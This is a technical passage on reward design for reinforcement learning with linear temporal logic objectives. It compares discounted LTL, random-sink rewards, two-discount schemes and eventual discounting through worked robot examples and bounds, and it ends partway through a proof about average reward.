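Discounted LTL scores events by when they happen, without random deadlines. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman designed it in *Discounting in LTL* (2014) to measure how well hardware and software meet a specification, and Alur and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning. In their version, F_λ report scores λⁿ if the first report comes at step n, and 0 if it never comes. G_λ ¬stairs scores 1 − λᵐ if the first fall comes at step m, and 1 if it never comes. The score of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two scores.

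If λ = 1 − μ, the two logics agree on each of these operators, and the score for "eventually" is the discounted payment γᵀ again, with γ = λ. Both logics therefore inherit the reversals described above. They differ on combinations such as F report ∧ G ¬stairs, where geometric LTL multiplies the two scores because the operators expire independently. With μ = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, four runs score as follows:

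| Run | Ordinary LTL | Geometric LTL | Discounted LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| reports at step 20, never falls | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| reports at step 200, never falls | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| reports at step 20, first falls at step 50 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| never reports, never falls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The run with the fall breaks the ordinary rule, yet under both new logics it beats the run that reports safely at step 200.

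Discounted LTL can give a contradictory formula a fairly high score. No run satisfies G charger ∧ F ¬charger, "always stay on the charger and eventually leave it". But a robot that leaves at step k scores the smaller of λᵏ and 1 − λᵏ, which is about 0.5 at best. The best time to leave is step 69 for λ = 0.99 and step 693 for λ = 0.999. The robot therefore needs more memory to count the steps as λ approaches 1. Alur and colleagues prove that if the operators in a formula have different discount factors, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory.

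What these logics offer in exchange is learnability. A learning algorithm has a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") if, after a bounded number of samples, its policy is near-optimal with high probability. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that such an algorithm exists whenever the objective is uniformly continuous. This means that for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Ordinary F report fails this test, because two runs can agree for a million steps before one of them reports and the other never does. F_λ report passes, because the scores of two such runs differ by at most λᴴ. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not by itself make a rule unlearnable.)

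Yang and colleagues show that every geometric LTL formula passes the test, and Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable. The horizon for discounted LTL is 459 steps when λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The proof for geometric LTL bases its horizon on the time until all operators expire at the same step. For two operators with μ = 0.01, this gives about 46,000 steps, far more than the formula in the table needs.

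Alur and colleagues' general algorithm stores the whole history of labels up to the horizon, so its state space can grow exponentially. If all operators share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues can instead build a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that gives a reward on each transition. The discounted sum of these rewards equals the formula's score, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can optimise it. For F_λ report, the machine gives no reward before the report and a reward of 1 − λ at every step from then on.

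These guarantees apply to the new score, which can be nearly the same in two cases even when the original rule gives very different results. If the robot at the bottom of the stairs waits for an exit that opens with probability one in a million at each step, and it can report as soon as it leaves, it satisfies F report with probability 1. If there is no exit, that probability is 0. With λ = 0.99, F_λ report has a value of about 0.0001 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a learner can be near-optimal without finding out which case it is in.

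With nested operators, the new scores move further from the original rules. Alur and colleagues criticise geometric LTL as unclear for such formulas, though Yang and colleagues define it formally, with an independent sequence of expiry events for each temporal operator. In discounted LTL, the score of G_λ F_λ charger depends on the gaps between visits to the charger. A gap that starts at step n and lasts m steps has a penalty of λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and the score is 1 minus the largest penalty. With λ = 0.99, a robot that sits on the charger for 1,000 steps and then leaves forever scores above 0.9999. A robot that returns every 50 steps forever scores only about 0.6, although only this robot satisfies G F charger.

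## How can "infinitely often" be turned into a discounted reward?

A recurrence rule such as G F charger is never completed at a single moment, so an obvious approach is to reward the robot at every visit. In the product MDP, the robot receives a reward of 1 in each accepting state and 0 elsewhere, and a standard algorithm maximises the discounted sum. The robot keeps receiving rewards forever if it satisfies the rule and eventually stops receiving them if it doesn't.

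Voloshin and colleagues give a two-action example in which this scheme fails. Action A always leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state where the agent can stay, and otherwise to a sink with no accepting states. In the warehouse, A could lead to a charger that the robot has to leave after each visit, and B to one that lies across the stairwell landing but where the robot can stay forever.

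If discounting starts at the first possible visit, A is worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and B is worth α/(1 − γ). With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, A is worth 50.3 and B is worth 90. The robot therefore learns to choose B, which breaks the rule one time in ten, even though A never breaks it.

B has the higher value exactly when α > 1/(1 + γ). Voloshin and colleagues write that B wins for any γ once α is between 1/2 and 1. This is slightly too strong, because A wins when α = 0.9 and γ is below 1/9. Their broader point still holds, since for every γ above 0 there is some α below 1 that makes B win. Raising γ helped with "eventually", but here it makes the problem worse by lowering the threshold for α towards 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the learner ranks policies by how often they visit accepting states, which is half of all steps for A and 90% on average for B. The rule, however, only requires that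 the visits never stop.

Jackermeier and Abate (2024) accept this fault in *DeepLTL*, which trains agents to follow LTL instructions not seen during training. They discount every step so that agents make progress quickly, and they acknowledge that the resulting policy may not maximise the satisfaction probability. They expect that probability to remain high in general, but the reward does not ensure it. In the two-action example with γ = 0.99, the agent gives up certain success for a 51% chance.

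### Early rewards from Rabin automata

The first rewards for omega-regular rules came from deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every such rule. Each automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of transition sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses transitions in B finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. According to Hahn and colleagues' 2018 paper, Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014 to pick one pair, reward transitions in G with R₊ and penalise transitions in B with R₋. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every reward-maximising policy also does so, provided R₋/R₊ is large enough and γ is close enough to 1.

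Hahn and colleagues refute this with a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner and must eventually stay forever in one of the two neighbouring cells, without ever entering the opposite corner. Each move takes the agent to the neighbouring cell in its row with probability p, and otherwise to the one in its column. The agent can satisfy the requirement with certainty by moving once and then staying where it lands.

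But each Rabin pair covers only one of the good cells. An agent that lands in the other one gets no reward for staying there, so it moves again and risks the forbidden corner. With p = 1/2, it ends up in the rewarded cell with probability only 2/3.

Even rules that need only one pair cause problems. For G F charger, the set B is empty, so the scheme penalises nothing and only counts visits. Hahn and colleagues show this with their own version of the two-action example. They therefore switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata, whose single acceptance condition removes the choice between pairs, and changed the reward so that it no longer favoured frequent visits.

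### Ending the run at random

The construction adds a goal sink to the product MDP. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and otherwise continues as before. When it reaches the sink, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Without discounting, its expected reward is the probability of reaching the sink.

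A run with n accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζⁿ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however far apart they are. Action A therefore scores 1 and action B scores α, whatever the value of ζ. For any policy,

Pr(sink) = Pr(satisfies the rule) + E[(1 − ζᴺ) · 1(violates the rule)],

where N is the number of accepting transitions in the run without the sink. The last term is an error in the policy's favour. It comes from runs that would have broken the rule but reached the sink first.

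The error disappears as ζ approaches 1. Since 1 − ζᴺ is at most (1 − ζ)N, the error is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final set of recurring states. To see why maximising Pr(sink) eventually gives an optimal policy, consider only deterministic stationary policies on the product. There are finitely many of them, and they include an optimal one. Let δ be the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best, and let f_max be the largest value of f for any policy and starting state. Choose ζ so that (1 − ζ)f_max < δ. A policy that is not optimal then has

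Pr(sink) ≤ Pr(satisfies) + (1 − ζ)f_max < Pr(satisfies) + δ ≤ best satisfaction probability.

An optimal policy reaches the sink with at least the best satisfaction probability, so it always scores higher. If f_max is 50 and δ is 0.01, any ζ above 0.9998 is close enough to 1. When some policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in principle, because only such a policy can reach the sink with certainty.

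A learner with noisy estimates may still need a high ζ. In one of Hahn and colleagues' tests, the agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a trap, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting end component. A chain of 20 accepting transitions would score above 0.999999 with ζ = 0.5, about 0.18 with ζ = 0.99 and about 0.002 with ζ = 0.9999. With low ζ, the learner valued both chains equally and mixed them, so it satisfied the rule with probability 0.5. With higher ζ, it chose the second chain and satisfied the rule with probability 1.

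However, high values of ζ make the reward rare. With ζ = 0.99, an agent that follows the rule takes an average of 100 accepting transitions to receive a reward.

### Two discount factors

In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) reward the agent each time it visits an accepting state. The reward is 1 − γ_B, and all later rewards are multiplied by γ_B. In any other state the agent earns nothing, and later rewards are multiplied by γ, which is much closer to 1.

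If γ were exactly 1, a run with n accepting visits would earn (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_Bⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γ_Bⁿ. This equals the probability of reaching Hahn and colleagues' sink with ζ = γ_B. With γ below 1, the time between visits costs something. If the agent returns to an accepting state every m steps, the value of that state is

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γᵐ⁻¹) ≈ 1/(1 + (m − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)).

The ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) therefore determines how heavily the scheme penalises gaps. Bozkurt and colleagues require it to go to 0 as γ goes to 1. The choice γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ) meets this condition. If the two discount factors were equal, the scheme would reduce to the simple one with every reward multiplied by 1 − γ, and action A's value would tend to 1/2. But γ_B must also approach 1, or accepting visits on the way to a violation would contribute too much to the value.

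Under this condition, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every stationary policy converges to its satisfaction probability. Their proof bounds two errors separately. γ controls how much value satisfying runs lose through the time they take to reach and revisit accepting states, and γ_B controls how much violating runs gain from the accepting states they pass before settling into a component with none.

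They tested the scheme with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, which makes (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) equal to 0.001. In one grid, the shortest route to a safe resting place carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the learned policy took a different route that satisfied the rule with probability 1. In another grid, a robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. That rule required an automaton with 47 states and a product MDP with 940 states.

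### Denser rewards

In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues connect the sink to the two discounts in two steps. They first keep the sink but give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, including the one that ends the run. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, so the expected total reward is Pr(sink)/(1 − ζ), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

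They then remove the sink and give a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third, and so on. This discount replaces the chance of surviving the earlier transitions, so the expected reward doesn't change. Voloshin and colleagues later analysed discounting only at accepting visits under the name eventual discounting. If the learning algorithm adds its own discount γ at every step, this is equivalent to Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with γ_B = ζγ. In this version, ζ makes the reward match the rule, while γ only helps the algorithm converge.

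For the two-action example with α = 0.9, the schemes give these values:

| Scheme | Parameters | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 per visit, ordinary discounting | γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 90 |
| Reward 1 on reaching the sink | ζ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward 1 per visit until the sink | ζ = 0.99 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward discounted only at visits | ζ = 0.99 | 100 | 90 |
| Two discount factors | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

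*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes* also compares these rewards on eleven benchmark problems using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The sink and the visit-discounted reward performed about equally well overall. In one grid with random wind, the fastest successful settings took about 52 seconds with the sink and 4 with the visit-discounted reward, but on a large frozen-lake problem they took 0.9 seconds with the sink and 2.1 with the visit-discounted reward. The undiscounted total did worse because its rewards vary so much that Q-learning overestimated values by up to 3.5 times.

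The learner took longer with the simple reward on most problems, but it found the correct policy even on a version of the two-action problem with α = 0.9. Hahn and colleagues point out that this policy does not maximise the simple reward, so the learner found it only because it had not converged.

### Rewarding only the visits still due

Related work keeps one constant discount and changes which visits earn a reward. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) use automata with several accepting sets, all of which a run must visit infinitely often. For G F charger ∧ G F dock, one set would stand for the charger and another for the dock. The algorithm keeps a list, called the "accepting frontier", of the sets the agent has yet to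 visit in the current round. A visit to a listed set earns a fixed reward and removes that set from the list. Further visits to the same set earn nothing until the agent has visited all the others, so the robot can't keep collecting reward by sitting on the charger.

This prevents the agent from neglecting one of the sets, but it does not remove the preference for speed. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), a later version of the method, the frontier never drops the last remaining set. If the automaton has only one accepting set, every visit to that set earns the reward. A constant discount below 1 then leads to the same mistake in the two-action example.

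Hasanbeig and colleagues reply that Hahn and colleagues overlooked that the method learns in episodes and allows a discount factor of 1. Neither feature alone fixes the simple reward. Without discounting, action A earns about 50 on average and action B about 90 in 100-step episodes, and both expected totals are infinite in endless episodes. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes* describes the constant discount as not technically correct but usually good in practice.

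A reward based on the frontier depends on past visits, so it may not be a function of the current product state. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) extend the automaton in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* so that its state records which accepting sets the agent has visited. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* includes a proposition that the current automaton state already determines the frontier.

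### What "close enough to 1" depends on

The guarantees for the sink and the two discounts hold once a parameter is close enough to 1. Oura and colleagues also prove their scheme optimal only when the discount factor is "sufficiently close to one". In each case the threshold depends on the MDP, through δ and f_max for the sink. For the two discounts, Bozkurt and colleagues need the error in every value to be less than half the smallest positive difference between two policies' satisfaction probabilities. A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate any of these quantities.

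No single ζ works for every MDP. Suppose the robot can sit on a charger at the top of the stairs, where it slips with probability q at each step and then never gets back. It eventually falls with probability 1, so it satisfies G F charger with probability 0. It nevertheless reaches the goal sink with probability

(1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ(1 − q)).

With ζ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, this is 0.91. If the only alternative satisfies the rule with probability 0.5 and earns nothing when it fails, the learner chooses the charger on the stairs. It chooses correctly only if ζ is above 1/(1 + q), which is about 0.999 for q = 0.001 and 0.999999 for q = 0.000001. For any fixed ζ below 1, the learner chooses wrongly if q is small enough.

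The second discount factor makes the score also depend on the time between visits. With Bozkurt and colleagues' values of 0.99 and 0.99999, a robot that is certain to return to its charger every 1,000 steps scores about 0.50, much less than action B would.

These errors matter even more when the rule is a constraint with a threshold. A designer might replace "satisfy the rule with probability at least 0.9" with "reach the sink with probability at least 0.9". The robot on the stairs meets the second requirement but never the first. Unlike the discounted reward for "eventually", the sink probability is never less than the satisfaction probability, so only a low value is conclusive. Raising the threshold to 0.9 + (1 − ζ)f_max would make the constraint sound, but this requires a bound on f_max. With two discounts, the value can be higher or lower than the satisfaction probability.

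Worst-case bounds on the learning discount offer little practical help. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes* quotes one for replacing an undiscounted total with a discounted one. For n states and transition probabilities that are fractions with numerators and denominators up to M, any γ above

1 − 1/((n!)² · 2²ⁿ⁺³ · M^(2n²))

preserves the optimal policy. For seven states, as in the warehouse product, and M = 10, this γ differs from 1 by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹¹. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish it from 1. Most problems need nothing so extreme, but the learner cannot tell whether its own problem is an exception.

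In practice, designers tune the parameters, which can lead them to choose settings that produce suboptimal policies. To compare reward schemes, Hahn and colleagues ran 207,900 training runs and first selected settings using only the learner's own value estimates, as a designer without a model would have to. They then checked the resulting policies with a model checker, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities from the full MDP. The fastest setting selected for the sink gave a policy that fell more than 1% short of the best satisfaction probability on six of the eleven problems, compared with two for the visit-discounted reward.

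### When one discount equals 1

Several methods allow γ = 1 outside accepting states, which removes the penalty for slow returns. Most algorithms compute values with the Bellman equation, in which a state's value equals its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that this equation can have more than one solution when γ = 1.

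Their example has three states. From the first, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. The accepting state's equation is V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V, so V = 1. The rejecting state's equation is V = V, which is true for any number. The correct value is 0, because the agent earns nothing there, but V = 2 also satisfies the equation and makes the rejecting state look better than the accepting one. The reward is still defined correctly, but the equation alone is not enough to find the rejecting state's value.

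Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the solution is unique and correct if γ is below 1. With γ = 1, it is unique and correct provided that every state in a rejecting component has value 0. (These components are sets of states that the policy never leaves and that contain no accepting state.)

Starting all estimates at 0 handles the three-state example, since Q-learning would never change the rejecting state's estimate. Bozkurt and colleagues had warned that starting them at 1 would not work. But starting at 0 can also fail. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes* describes a state with a risky action, which can lead to the goal sink or to a dead end, and a waiting action that leaves the agent in place. After a lucky streak, the estimate for the risky action can get close to 1, although the state's true value is below 3/4. Q-learning then copies that estimate to the waiting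 action. Later failures lower the estimate for the risky action, but the estimate for waiting can never fall, because its update uses the higher of the two.

Enforcing Xuan and colleagues' condition directly would require information about which components are rejecting, which a learner without the transition graph doesn't have. Keeping γ slightly below 1 avoids this requirement, but the right value of γ then depends again on how long the agent takes to return to accepting states.

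## What does eventual discounting guarantee?

Eventual discounting applies the discount only when the agent visits an accepting state, so the steps between visits cost nothing. Voloshin and colleagues define it on the product MDP as

V = E[Σ Γₜ · 1(the state at step t is accepting)].

Γ starts at 1. It is multiplied by γ after each step in an accepting state and stays the same after any other step. The first accepting visit is therefore worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however many steps separate them.

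In the two-action example, action A earns 1/(1 − γ) and action B earns 0.9/(1 − γ), which gives the 100 and 90 in the previous section's table. A has the higher value for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, even though its visits come half as often.

### A test of random length

If a run makes N accepting visits in total, it earns 1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives a normalised value between 0 and 1:

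(1 − γ)V = E[1 − γᴺ],

where γᴺ counts as 0 if N is infinite. A run that satisfies the rule contributes exactly 1. A run that breaks it ought to contribute 0, but it contributes 1 − γᴺ for the visits it made before they stopped.

The random sink from the previous section gives the same formula, because a run with N accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᴺ. If ζ = γ, the normalised value of a policy equals its probability of reaching the sink.

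Hahn, Perez and colleagues proved this in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), three years before Voloshin and colleagues' paper. They called the reward "ζ-biased" and preferred it to Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme because it needs one discount parameter instead of two. Their proof first rewards every accepting transition and then replaces the sink with a discount, as described in the previous section.

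The normalised value is therefore the probability that the policy passes a test of random length. The test stops with probability 1 − γ after each accepting visit, and the policy passes if it keeps making accepting visits until the test stops. With γ = 0.999, the test lasts 1,000 visits on average, so policies whose visits usually continue for much longer than that are hard to distinguish from those whose visits never stop.

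### A bound for every γ

Since every satisfying run contributes 1, the normalised value is never below the satisfaction probability. To limit how far above it can be, write γᴺ as e^(−N log(1/γ)), using the natural logarithm. Because e⁻ˣ is at least 1 − x, a failing run contributes at most N log(1/γ). Let O be the expected number of accepting visits on the runs that break the rule, or 0 if there are none. Then every policy has

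Pr(satisfies) ≤ (1 − γ)V ≤ Pr(satisfies) + log(1/γ) · O.

This is Voloshin and colleagues' main lemma, and their theorem follows from it. Let π̂ be a policy that maximises V, and let π be any other policy. Then

Pr(π satisfies) ≤ (1 − γ)V(π) ≤ (1 − γ)V(π̂) ≤ Pr(π̂ satisfies) + log(1/γ) · O(π̂).

So π̂ falls short of the best achievable satisfaction probability by at most log(1/γ) · O(π̂). Voloshin and colleagues state a looser bound of 2 log(1/γ) times the largest value of O over all policies. Their factor of 2 comes from allowing V to overestimate or underestimate the satisfaction probability, both for π̂ and for the policy that maximizes it, although their proof shows that V never underestimates it.

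The same argument applies to a learner that has not quite found the maximum. If its normalised value is within ε of the best, the shortfall grows by at most ε. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 in the unnormalised value V corresponds to ε = 0.01.

The guarantees in the previous section ensure an optimal policy once a parameter is close enough to 1, whereas this theorem bounds the loss at every γ. The mathematics is nearly the same, since the 2018 proof by Hahn and colleagues already bounded the sink's error by (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles.

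Suppose the robot chooses once, at the start, between two chargers. The old charger will work exactly 50 more times. The new one will work forever, but to reach it the robot has to cross the stairwell landing, where it falls and breaks with probability 0.1. With the old charger, the robot makes 50 accepting visits but satisfies G F charger with probability 0. With the new one, it satisfies the rule with probability 0.9 and makes no accepting visits when it fails. The largest O is therefore 50, from the old charger.

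| γ | Normalised value, old charger | Normalised value, new charger | Actual shortfall | Voloshin and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 5.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 |

The new charger has the higher value once γ is above about 0.955, but the bound requires a higher γ to rule out the old charger. Choosing the old charger would mean a loss of 0.9, and the bound falls below 0.9 only when γ is above about 0.991.

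### Policies that fail very late

In a finite product MDP, some deterministic stationary policy maximises V, and there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. The largest O among them, m, is finite, so the shortfall is at most 2m log(1/γ) and goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot calculate m, just as it cannot calculate f_max for the sink.

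If policies can randomise, there may be no largest O. Suppose a robot on its charger can either stay or leave the building forever. One deterministic policy always stays and never breaks the rule, and the other leaves after a single visit, so m = 1. A policy that leaves with probability q after each visit makes 1/q visits on average before it fails, and 1/q grows without limit as q approaches 0.

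Voloshin and colleagues suggest that O may stay finite if the sets of policies and transition functions are compact (closed and bounded, for example) and the transitions are continuous, but they leave the exact conditions to future work. In the charger example, q ranges over the compact interval from 0 to 1 and the transition probabilities vary continuously with q, yet O has no upper limit, so some further condition is needed. Maximizing V still gives the right policy in this example, because V is highest at q = 0.

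The surrogate does choose wrongly if q = 0 is not available. Many neural-network policies give every action a positive probability, so q can be very small but never 0. Take a policy that leaves the accepting loop for good with probability 0.00001 per visit. Like the robot on the charger at the top of the stairs, it eventually fails with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0. The formula for that robot's chance of reaching the sink gives this policy a normalised value of 0.99 for γ = 0.999. Its failing runs make 100,000 visits on average, so the theorem's bound on the shortfall is at least 200, which is too loose to be useful because a probability can't be off by more than 1. If the only alternative satisfies the rule with probability 0.98 and makes no visits when it fails, the learner rejects it and loses 0.98 in satisfaction probability.

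Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that if O has no upper limit, some failing policies are "indistinguishable from actual probability-optimal policies until the heat death of the universe". They reply that computers have finite precision, so they can represent only finitely many policies and the finite bound applies. They add that even when the surrogate picks a failing policy, that policy is hard to tell from a successful one. They also suspect that no method can avoid this problem for LTL in general without strong assumptions about the environment.

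The point about precision is correct but of little practical use. If the smallest leaving probability a computer can represent is 10⁻¹⁶, O can reach 10¹⁶. γ would then have to be within 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of 1 to bring the bound down to 0.01, and double-precision arithmetic rounds such a γ to 1.

How hard it is to recognise a failing policy depends on γ. A robot that charges every ten minutes and leaves with probability 0.00001 per visit lasts about two years on average, which may be longer than anyone plans to use it. But with γ = 0.99, a policy that leaves with probability 0.001 per visit has a normalised value of 0.91, so it beats an alternative that satisfies the rule with probability 0.9. This policy lasts only about a week on average, so anyone who watched the robot for a month would probably see it fail.

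Voloshin and colleagues mention two ways around this problem. For "reach a zone and stay there", and for systems whose motion depends on the controls in a simple enough way, a designer may be able to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the system moves towards its target and so can prove that the system will stay there. The other is to require good behaviour for a long but finite time, which changes the rule. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, providing guarantees for learning LTL objectives in continuous state and action spaces is still an open problem.

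### Optimising it in practice

Ordinary discounting helps a learner converge because each Bellman update multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most γ. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) notes that a surrogate reward with no discount between visits to accepting states lacks this property. In a non-accepting state, the update carries over the next state's error without reducing it. If the robot returns to its charger every 1,000 steps, the largest error shrinks by a factor of γ only once per 1,000 sweeps through the states. With γ = 0.99, halving the error takes about 69,000 sweeps instead of 69. In a rejecting component, the error may never shrink, which is why Xuan and colleagues require the value there to be 0.

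Finite episodes bring back the preference for frequent visits. Suppose the learner stops each episode after 100 steps and adds up only the rewards it has seen. With γ = 0.99, action A makes 50 visits and has a normalised value of 0.39. Action B makes 100 visits with probability 0.9 and has a normalised value of 0.57, so the learner chooses B again. A has the higher value only if episodes last more than about 440 steps, or about 4,400 steps for γ = 0.999. Raising γ to tighten the bound therefore requires longer episodes. An algorithm can avoid the cut-off by adding an estimate of the last state's future value, but then it depends on the slowly converging estimates just described.

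*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) gives a more extreme comparison. One policy visits an accepting state at each of the first 1,000 steps and never again, while another visits once every 1,000 steps forever. Under eventual discounting with γ = 0.99, their normalised values are 0.99996 and 1. The order is right, but noise in the estimates could easily hide the difference. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the policy that keeps returning makes only 100 visits and scores 0.63, so it wrongly ranks below the policy that stops. The paper recommends starting with a smaller discount factor, which usually makes training more stable, and raising it gradually until training no longer converges.

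Eventual discounting also gives the agent no reason to hurry. A robot that keeps doubling the time between visits to its charger earns the full value of 100, the same as one that returns every ten steps. This is correct for a rule that only requires visits "infinitely often", but few designers would be happy with the robot's behavior or its long training time. A designer who cares about the gaps between visits has to add a deadline to the rule or discount time steps as well.

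The reward is also sparse. If a task is to visit several places in turn, the agent may receive no reward until it completes a whole round by chance.

### Counterfactual replay

Voloshin and colleagues tackle the sparse reward by reusing each recorded step. The designer knows the automaton, so for any movement in the environment the learner can calculate what would have happened from every automaton state, including any jumps. One real step then yields several training examples, and the agent can practise the second half of a task before it has ever finished the first. They tested this in five settings with ten random seeds each:

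- a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent had to keep visiting two areas and avoid a third;
- a Pacman grid, where it had to collect food while avoiding a ghost;
- a continuous plane, where it had to reach a zone and stay there;
- the same plane, where it had to alternate between two zones and avoid a third;
- a driving simulator, where it had to circle a track without crashing.

Replay clearly sped up learning in every setting except the driving simulator. The learned policies appeared to do their tasks, but Voloshin and colleagues judged this by looking at the agents' paths. They note that calculating a final policy's satisfaction probability is an open problem outside finite state and action spaces. The baseline was the same method without replay, so the experiments do not compare eventual discounting with other surrogates.

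The bound also guarantees little in these settings. The Q-learning runs on the plane used γ = 0.95 and episodes of 20 or 50 steps. At that γ, the bound is above 1 unless O is below about 10. The runs with continuous actions kept random noise in every action throughout training. If that noise gives the agent at least a fixed positive probability of leaving its zone on each step, no policy with such noise can satisfy "reach the zone and stay there" with probability above 0.

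### Changes in later systems

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* keeps the eventual discount but gives part of the reward between accepting visits. Its method, CyclER, lists the routes through the automaton from one accepting visit to the next and splits a reward of 1 equally among the transitions of each route. It then rewards the agent along whichever route gives the agent the most reward. If the task is to visit red, green and yellow zones, an agent that reaches only red and green can receive 2/3 instead of nothing.

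On a continuous plane with that task, CyclER's policies trained on the temporal rule alone averaged 2.2 accepting visits per run, compared with 0.8 for Voloshin and colleagues' counterfactual replay. In two harder robot simulations, policies trained with counterfactual replay on the rule alone averaged 0 and 0.6 visits.

CyclER's guarantee assumes a limit M, the same for every policy, on how late a failing run can make its last accepting visit. The normalised value is then within ε of the satisfaction probability if γ is at least (1 − ε)^(1/(M+1)). For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, γ must be at least about 0.99999. The assumption excludes policies that leave with an arbitrarily small probability, so it does not solve the problem they pose.

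Jackermeier and Abate extend the theorem to an agent that receives a random formula at the start of each episode. The bound has the same form, but the satisfaction probability and the visits on failing runs are averaged over formulas. Their method, DeepLTL, discounts every step for the sake of speed. They describe how to adapt it to eventual discounting by giving the policy information about which automaton transitions are accepting, but they leave the experiment to future work.

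DeepLTL and CyclER include the current visit when discounting, which the original definition does not, so the first visit is worth γ instead of 1. With a reward of 1 per visit, this multiplies every value by γ and leaves the best policy unchanged. But a policy that always satisfies the rule then has a normalised value of γ, so the lemma no longer holds exactly as written.

In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) also present an objective that rewards accepting visits under a constant discount. They acknowledge that the discount introduces a bias and that removing it requires a slightly more sophisticated objective.

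For tasks that never end, the evaluations of DeepLTL and of Abate and colleagues' agent both report the average number of accepting visits per episode. On the simpler endless tasks in one grid world, for example, Abate and colleagues' agent averaged 7.13 visits and DeepLTL 6.15. This measure favours frequent visits, just as the constant discount does. In the two-action example, it would rank action B above action A, so it cannot show how much satisfaction probability these systems lose by not using eventual discounting.

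## Does average reward avoid the faults of discounting?

Replacing the discounted sum with a long-run average does not by itself fix the two-action example, because action B still visits accepting states more often than action A. The average does remove the effect of delay, which no discounted reward can do in every environment.

### A limit on every discounted reward

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who knows the states, actions and labels but must choose a reward and a discount factor γ without knowing the transition probabilities. The choice preserves optimality if, for all transition probabilities, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues prove that no choice preserves optimality for every set of states, even for a rule as simple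 as F dock.

Their counterexample has four states. Suppose the robot starts at a fork. The left road leads to the dock with probability p, and otherwise the robot breaks down for good. The right road leads to a gate, which opens with probability q at each step and lets the robot through to the dock. The proof takes any reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 per step, and finds values of p and q that defeat it:

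1. Suppose first that p = 1 and q = 0. Only the left road reaches the dock, so it must earn more than waiting at the gate forever. Call the difference ε.
2. Everything after step t is worth at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this at most ε/2.
3. Now make q positive, but so small that the gate almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps. The right road then earns at most slightly more than ε/2 above the reward for waiting forever, so the left road still earns more.
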